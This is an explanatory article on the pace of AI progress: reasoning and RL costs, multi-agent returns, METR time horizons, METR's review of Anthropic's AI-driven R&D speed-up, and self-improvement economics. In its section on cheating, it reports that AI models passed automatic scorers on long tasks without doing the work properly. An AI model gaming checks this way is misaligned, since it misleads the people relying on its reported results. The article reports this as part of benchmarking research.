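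Each step of this calculation is rough, and small errors can change the result greatly because they affect the exponent. If RL improved accuracy as steeply as longer reasoning does, the millionfold increase would shrink to a thousandfold. Ord was also writing when pretraining seemed to have stalled, and he concluded that longer reasoning was the only form of scaling left. The rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 contradicts that conclusion, though it doesn't reduce the compute RL needs.

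#### A bill that recurs

Ord is also concerned about how RL improves a model. In one of his examples, RL made the model somewhat more accurate even when its answers stayed the same length. But it also taught the model to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which raised accuracy much more. The developer or its customer must pay for those extra tokens on every use.

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and answers a billion questions. Training then adds ten cents to the cost of each answer. If a short answer costs one cent to produce and one with long reasoning costs 30 cents, the reasoning costs more than the training. Doubling the number of questions would halve the training cost per answer to five cents, but each long answer would still cost 30 cents to produce.

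The extra cost can be hard to justify when a person would do the job cheaply. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord gave the example of an expensive preview version of o3 working on a puzzle that his ten-year-old child could solve. He thought someone on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, would solve it for less than $5.

But Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that inference costs have risen partly because models now complete larger tasks. A model uses more tokens to build a whole program than to write a ten-line script, just as a programmer would charge more for the program. The model becomes less competitive with a person only if it needs more tokens for the same task. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably does not come from an unsustainable rise in spending on the same tasks.

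### How quickly the same ability becomes cheaper

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's argument, including that RL lets models attempt harder tasks largely by making longer outputs useful, and that those outputs are expensive at first. It disputes how long they stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

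Epoch AI estimates that the cost of doing a given task with AI falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. It falls because developers train small models on the reasoning of large ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and improve the software that runs them. Newer chips also do more calculations per dollar. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

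This trend could slow, because there is probably a minimum size below which a model can't do demanding work. Small models trained on the answers of larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in less familiar situations. The saving may therefore be smaller than measured when a customer gives a small model a job that no benchmark covers.

Epoch AI points out that Ord's evidence on RL is also thin, because he reads slopes from a few points on charts without numbers. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, a common RL method. If OpenAI had made a similar improvement since o1, Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to about 100. But those experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, and OpenAI has not published a newer curve.

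#### Price per token and price per finished task

Prices also fell quickly before reasoning models became common. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied by task. Epoch AI now considers this weak evidence about the cost of reasoning, because a model with cheaper tokens may use many more of them.

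Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoid part of this problem by collecting data on the cost of running whole benchmarks. They found that the price of reaching a given score had fallen very quickly in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, but that much of the progress in top scores had required more expensive models. Ord and Epoch AI can therefore both be right, because customers who always want the best model may pay more each year even as the price of a given level of ability falls quickly.

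Benchmark prices still leave out what a business pays for failed attempts. Suppose an old model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while a new one costs $3 and succeeds 75% of the time. A finished task costs $5 with the old model and $4 with the new one. If an employee also spends $2 worth of time checking each attempt, those costs rise to $15 and $6.67, making the new model less than half as expensive per finished task.

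A chip shortage could counteract falling prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* suggests that the best models may become more expensive while most users move to cheaper ones, which would affect who has access to the strongest AI.

### Do more agents help?

A developer can also give a task to many AI agents at once. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, often using tools such as a web browser. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If every agent ran the whole time, a single agent would need about 100 years to do the same amount of work.

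Developers may soon be able to run far more AI agents. In *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* (2026), Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates that the memory on those chips could support 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once.

In October, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that such numbers would add much less intelligence than people expect. He compared several possible rates of return. If output grows with the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. With an exponent of 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output, and with still weaker returns, each tenfold increase adds less than the last.

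Naam thinks the best evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse on hard problems. He contrasts this with forecasts in which automated researchers greatly speed up AI progress. One forecast assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers they write. Another assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. His charts compare these assumptions with experimental results for up to 100 agents and extend the curves to a billion agents, a ten-millionfold extrapolation. Naam says he would like more data.

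#### Where teams lose time and information

Naam accepts that agents can finish many problems faster by working in parallel. How much faster depends on how much of the work they can divide. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tests a rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel, and s is the number of agents. If p is 90%, ten agents finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, and 100 agents finish about 9.2 times as fast. The speedup can never exceed ten times, because one agent must still do the remaining tenth step by step. In the experiments, this law gave a clear upper limit on the speedup, and teams gained almost nothing on tasks where each step depended on the last.

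A team of agents can do worse than one agent if the task is badly divided. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 experiments in which researchers gave single agents and teams the same token budgets. Teams did 81% better at financial analysis, where different agents could study sales and costs separately. They did 39% to 70% worse at planning in Minecraft, because every action changed the materials available for the next. Using a team rarely helped once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task.

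Some apparent benefits of teamwork between AI agents come from using more compute. Anthropic's multi-agent research tool uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*. When Stanford researchers gave single agents and teams the same compute, the single agent nearly always did at least as well, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents*. They think agents lose information whenever they pass results to one another. Teams did better when the text was badly corrupted, and teamwork helped weaker models more than stronger ones. The study covered only text reasoning, so it doesn't show how teams compare with single agents on long jobs with tools.

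Adding agents also increases the number of tokens used for communication. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that token use grew with the square of the number of agents, so doubling the agents quadrupled it. As the team grew, performance often rose to a peak and then fell. On logic and abstract algebra, accuracy could fall from the start.

Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes. If ten agents give the same wrong answer, a vote among them will confirm it. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a formula for how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. Adding agents keeps bringing in new information if one of the formula's constants, β, is positive, but that information reaches a hard limit if β is near zero. A developer can estimate β from a small trial before paying for a large team.

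#### What large teams have achieved

Results on AI research tasks also suggest diminishing returns. *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of agents that carry out such research, fits a formula in which performance P depends on the number of agents N and the working time t:

P = 100 × g/(g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

The constants α, β and γ come from the fit, and this β is unrelated to the one above. Each doubling of a large team adds about the same amount to g, but P rises by less and less as g grows. These returns are eventually worse than logarithmic by Naam's classification. The formula also implies that a team would approach a perfect score with unlimited agents or time, which the researchers assumed rather than observed.

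Anthropic tested teams of up to 100 agents for its Claude Opus 5.5 system card, the technical report published with the model. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that most of the gain came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. With two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. This supports Naam's view that extra agents mostly add speed.

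Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, thinks 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as the 10,000 used for the Navier–Stokes result, but OpenAI has not paid for the comparison. He gives less than 10% of the credit to the use of many agents and most of the rest to a stronger model.

Ord's estimate of the returns is more favourable than Naam's. Economists use λ to measure how well people work in parallel, where 1 means that no effort is wasted. Ord puts λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, about the same as for human teams. A team of 100 would then work 10 to 25 times as fast as one agent, and a team of 10,000 would be 100 to 630 times as fast. If the same range applied to the model behind the Navier–Stokes result, a single agent would have needed between one and six years to produce it.

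Ord's power law and Naam's logarithmic returns are compatible if they describe different things. Ord is estimating how much sooner a team finishes work that one agent could do, while Naam is asking whether a larger team can solve problems that a smaller one can't. The strongest evidence against Naam is a September 2026 paper in which researchers from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley found that teams scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agent had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team reached the end. Understanding AI warns that the results cover only a few examples, but they are still a direct counterexample to the claim that a team only gets the same result sooner.

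The poor results from earlier experiments may also not apply to newer agents. The Stanford researchers used models such as Gemini 2.5, which came out before OpenAI revealed its training for teamwork. According to Brown, earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents distracted them. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages and a common goal. If such training reduces the overhead of working together, λ could rise.

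Faster agents may also help a developer build a better model sooner by speeding up the experiments in AI research. Brown doesn't expect teams of agents to make this research 100 times faster any time soon, but he doesn't rule out three times. Naam estimated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, published the month before his argument about agents, that the feedback from AI research to better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

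## Is progress speeding up or slowing down?

People who say AI is speeding up may mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that AI improves each year. A stronger claim is that it improves more each year than it did the year before. The strongest, which Naam's estimate concerns, is that better models will do the research that produces still better ones, and so keep the speed-up going.

People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. If a company's models score 100, 110, 120 and 130 in successive years, they are improving at a constant rate. If they score 100, 110, 125 and 145, progress is speeding up. But this may be only because the company keeps hiring more researchers, in which case the speed-up would end when the hiring stopped.

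Few people dispute that AI models improve each year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

It is harder to tell whether the rate has changed, because the answer depends on the scale used to measure progress. If the longest job a model can do grows from one hour to two, four and eight, each step adds more hours, but the length always doubles. Researchers usually call this steady progress, and see a speed-up only when the doublings come closer together. ECI points work similarly. In the version of the formula given earlier, with a = 0.1, every ten points multiply a model's odds of success on a benchmark by about 2.7.

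### Has the rate of improvement changed?

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, it estimated a rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index therefore shows one clear speed-up followed by two years of fairly steady progress.

The timing suggests that reasoning models caused the change. Epoch AI compared several curves on four measures of capability, using data from 2023 onward. On three of them, including the ECI and METR's time horizons, a single straight line fitted poorly, and the best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The choice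 of curve also affects forecasts, because an accelerating curve keeps getting steeper, while a switch to a steeper line happens only once.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. By this measure, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

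Estimates of the doubling time vary with the starting date. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated about 196 days using data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It later corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to a fifth. The UK's AI Security Institute and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have since estimated a doubling time of about four months. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, one that doubles every four months grows eightfold, and one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

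The newest measurements are too uncertain to show which of these rates is right. METR's estimate of about 12 hours in spring 2026 had an interval of 5 to 61 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Going from 5 to 61 hours takes about 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The interval is wide because METR has few tasks that are hard enough. According to Understanding AI, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The recent speed-up could therefore be a statistical artifact. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks.

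Cheating also affects results on the longest tasks. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate, meaning the model satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the work properly.

### Is a 50% success rate good enough?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, objects to the time-horizon chart. He argues that a 50% success rate is too low for most uses and that results on software engineering tasks are weak evidence of how well AI does other work.

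The choice of success rate makes an enormous difference to the result. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. Metavert gives METR's spring 2026 figures for the best public models as about 12 hours and 1.5 hours. A curve of the kind METR fits passes through both of those points if the chance of completing a task of t hours is

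1 / (1 + (t/12)^(2/3))

The formula then gives these results for other tasks:

| Length of task for a skilled person | Chance that the model completes it |
|---|---|
| 44 seconds | 99% |
| 9 minutes | 95% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 96 hours | 20% |

The ends of the curve are much less reliable than the middle, because a few faulty tasks could easily distort a 99% success rate. But a business that needs the model to be right 99 times in 100 and can't check its work clearly can't give it a 12-hour job.

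METR replies that the 80% horizon has grown at much the same rate as the 50% horizon. In spring 2026 the 50% horizon was eight times as long, a difference of three doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, models will complete 12-hour tasks 80% of the time about a year after they first complete them half the time. Marcus's objection is therefore more relevant to when AI becomes useful for a given job than to the trend. However, the ratio isn't shrinking, so businesses that need high reliability will have to keep using models on much shorter tasks than the 50% horizon suggests.

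METR analysed nine benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. METR's *Featured Research* reports that the length of tasks models can complete grew at rates generally similar to the seven-month doubling in its original study. This is good evidence that the trend isn't limited to software. It doesn't show that models can do equally long tasks in every field, because task length can double at the same rate in two fields even if models can do tasks ten times as long in one of them.

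All these benchmarks still have answers that are fairly easy to check, unlike much real work. METR's *Notes* include a study of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. If those people were twice as slow as typical professionals on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. The bias would distort the trend only if it differed between short and long tasks.

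### What METR found inside Anthropic

Benchmarks of public models leave out the systems that developers use themselves. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development (R&D). METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later.

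Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR made two estimates that news reports often treat as one. The statistical estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

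The other estimate is METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence that the public can't see. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it allows for doubts about the index and how to interpret the rest of the evidence. The project staff disagreed, though most came to accept the central estimate.

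#### What the unreleased models add

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them by codename. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

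The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. The newer internal models matter more for the shape of the trend, because scores kept rising quickly after the jump with Claude Mythos in spring 2026. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

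METR's result and the steady rise in the ECI since 2024 can both be right, because Epoch AI tracks the best public model from any company, while METR compared one company with its own past. Anthropic could speed up while the public frontier moved at a constant rate if it was catching up with a rival or not releasing its best models. METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 as one reason it may have overestimated the speed-up. If a normal rate for those years would have been 25% higher, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

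The index also mostly covers tasks that are easy to verify, so the speed-up may be smaller for other work. METR says it may also have underestimated the speed-up, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and AECI has at times risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

#### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but no faster than before. Improvement in Anthropic's methods and data must therefore have sped up by more than the headline figure. Suppose compute had supplied half of the earlier progress, and better methods and data the other half. If compute kept contributing at the same rate, methods and data would have to improve about 2.8 times as fast for total progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

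METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI. Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic's overall pace is 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

According to METR's interviews, AI contributes mainly by assisting researchers. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it may soon be able to.

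The staff's estimates are far higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them quickly and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. A programmer who now does a day's work in an hour may still wait a week for the chips to run an experiment.

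Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an earlier claim of this kind, a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose the model if every technical employee instead did four hours of work in each hour. If that were true, Redwood Research would expect transformative AI much sooner, but it was unclear what Anthropic's employees had meant by productivity.

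METR has good reason to distrust such reports. In early 2025, it ran an experiment in which experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. For a later experiment, METR (2026) estimates that developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. But some developers declined to take part or withheld some tasks because they didn't want to work without AI, so the true gain could be much larger.

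Records of the code employees write avoid the problem of self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic models, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. In a simple model of this kind, a researcher who continues to spend a third of the working day on code would produce 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research. The argument depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

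Before the Mythos announcement, *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimated that AI had made research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. If METR is right, this forecast was too low, even though Greenblatt takes the possibility of very rapid progress seriously.

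#### How far can outsiders check the result?

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before METR published its findings. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details about what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that many of its conclusions match his own.

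Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its finding, and investors might welcome evidence of fast progress. But Anthropic had also called for the whole industry to slow down, so the finding was awkward for it. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. These facts make deliberate distortion less likely, but outsiders still can't test whether another group would have drawn the same conclusions from the evidence.

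The result also bears on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In the document for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted evidence.

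That depends partly on the baseline. METR compared the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic progressed faster at some earlier time, the ratio would be lower. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

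### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

The twofold speed-up measured so far is consistent with both steady progress at the new rate and further acceleration. If progress continues at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress by the old standard. If the pace instead doubled again each time AI gained another two years' worth by that standard, the first such gain would take 12 months, the second six, the third three, and so on, with no limit to the progress made within two years.

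Economists approach the question by comparing the feedback from better AI with the rising difficulty of research. A simple model assumes that AI systems do all the research, that the number of chips is fixed, and that algorithmic efficiency A grows at the rate

g = k × I^λ / A^d

Here, I is the amount of research effort, k is a constant, and λ measures how well researchers work in parallel, the same measure Ord applied to teams of agents. The exponent d measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones.

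Doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run roughly twice as many AI researchers, so I grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−d). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than d and slows down if d is larger, though AI keeps improving in both cases.

Researchers write the ratio λ/d as r, and the speed-up sustains itself if r is greater than 1. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. With r = 2, the next three doublings take about 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months. With r = 1, each takes six months. With r = 0.5, they take 12, 24 and 48 months.

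Researchers can estimate r from past data. When efficiency grows at a constant rate, the growth in research effort only offsets the increasing difficulty of further gains, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency triples in a year while effort doubles, r is about 1.6. Both rates are hard to measure, because researchers disagree about how fast efficiency grows, and effort includes the compute used for experiments as well as people's work.

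The need for compute to run experiments may also weaken the feedback. Suppose labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that research effort grows with the square root of each. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the number of AI researchers would multiply research effort by only about 1.4, and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. But AI might design experiments that need less compute, easing this limit.

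METR asked Anthropic about such limits and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. METR isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. A lack of visible bottlenecks over one year doesn't show that r is above 1, because diminishing returns can slow progress gradually without stopping it.

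Naam's estimate that the feedback is five to ten times too weak came two months before METR's assessment. METR's result is evidence that AI now contributes more to research than he had assumed, but that alone doesn't refute him. If AI speeds up each researcher by a fixed factor, progress moves to a faster rate and stays there. For the speed-up to sustain itself, each new model has to raise that factor enough to overcome the greater difficulty of the next improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 METR note by the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough.

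#### Methods that work only at scale

Some of the past growth in algorithmic efficiency may depend on larger training runs, which would make r look higher than it is. Some methods help large models far more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a network design that uses only part of the model for each token. The design might save 10% of the compute in a 10²⁰ FLOP run but 75% in a 10²⁵ FLOP run. If researchers discover the method while runs are small and measure its benefit after runs have grown, they credit research with a gain that came partly from more chips. This extra gain would disappear if AI did the research on a fixed number of chips.

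Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, thinks the error is small because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, so training runs have little time to grow between discovery and measurement. In another made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year later. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports that its methods have become about 3.3 times as efficient. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses a similar comparison, and allows a team about three months to adapt the old methods to the larger compute budget.

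To remove the effect of scale, Davidson would train a model with the 2026 methods using only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the corrected gain would be 2.5 times. The correction is much smaller than when training runs grow a thousandfold between discovery and measurement.

A correction of that size could still change the answer. The estimate of r uses growth rates, so comparing the logarithms of 3.3 and 2.5 shows that the correction lowers r by about 24%. An estimate of 2 would fall to about 1.5, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, just below the threshold of 1. Davidson's argument should therefore reassure people who believe in a self-sustaining speed-up only if the original estimate of r is well above 1. His numbers are invented, so he asks AI companies to publish measured results from training with new methods at the previous year's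 scale.

### What forecasters expect

The forecasts with the shortest timelines extend the recent speed-up. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration continues to compound, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, extrapolated this trend. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's conclusion that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might carry out nearly all of it by the end of that year. The data cover only six months, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The last tasks to be automated may also be much harder than the first.

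Todd had warned earlier that total revenue growth can accelerate even if no single company's growth does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), he found that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, its faster growth raised the overall rate. The same effect could appear in any measure that combines several developers.

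The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up dramatically. According to Mowshowitz, a twofold speed-up in October 2026 is several months ahead of that scenario. However, *AI 2027* measured only the acceleration of algorithmic progress, while METR measured the improvement in models from all causes, so the two multipliers are not directly comparable. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa simplified the group's forecasting model to eight parameters and got a much later date of about 2032 for AI to automate 99% of AI R&D. He did this before Anthropic released the figures on merged code that led him to estimate a large gain for its researchers.

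In July 2026, the combined forecast of about 1,800 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028. For the first general AI system, the combined forecast of about 1,900 people was October 2032. The second question has harder conditions, including the ability to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, so part of the four-year gap reflects robotics.

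The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, obtained far later dates in a survey published in June. Assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, in 2047. To meet the survey's definition, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is a much higher standard than automating research at one AI company, which explains part of the difference in dates. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Both the survey and the July figures from Metaculus came before METR's assessment.

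In a discussion of his essays on AI and compute, Ord said he expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. His concern about the rising cost of reinforcement learning and long reasoning, described earlier, does not depend on whether AI is speeding up research today, because a company can find better methods twice as fast and still run short of affordable ways to scale them. METR tentatively found that Anthropic faces no significant bottleneck in the 12 months to October 2027, which includes most of the first year of Ord's expected slowdown.

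## How long can the investment continue, and what could end it?

Beyond the 12 months that METR considered, progress depends on how much computing power the industry can build and on whether investors, lenders and customers keep paying for it.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it had identified when it published this estimate was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

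The largest data centres have grown almost as quickly. Epoch AI measures their computing capacity in multiples of Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022. The record rose from about 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. It has doubled every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year.

The world's total AI computing power is growing more slowly than before. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and a lull between chip generations could explain it.

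Frontier developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total AI compute for a while if they take a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the total in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If their compute started at 25% of the total and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it after about three years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production allowed.

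### What could run out by 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a forecast from August 2024, estimates the largest training run that each physical input would allow by the end of the decade.

| Input | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest training run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
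| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (unavoidable delays between steps of the calculation) | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 400 times that used to train Grok 4. Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips. If training compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would reach that size in late 2029. At 2.5-fold a year, the current rate for new chips, it would get there in early 2032.

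#### Power

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which needed about 27 megawatts to train. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected it to need only about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts (GW). It assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that less precise arithmetic would double that gain, and that training runs would last three times as long. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, later estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW.

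For comparison, Epoch AI puts Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 GW. 6 GW is only about 0.5% of US generating capacity, which is roughly 1,200 GW, but it is difficult to get that much power to a few sites in time. Epoch AI thought developers could add gas or solar plants within three to five years of deciding to, and that the equipment to power the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips. A developer with enough money could therefore get the power it needs, but it would take years.

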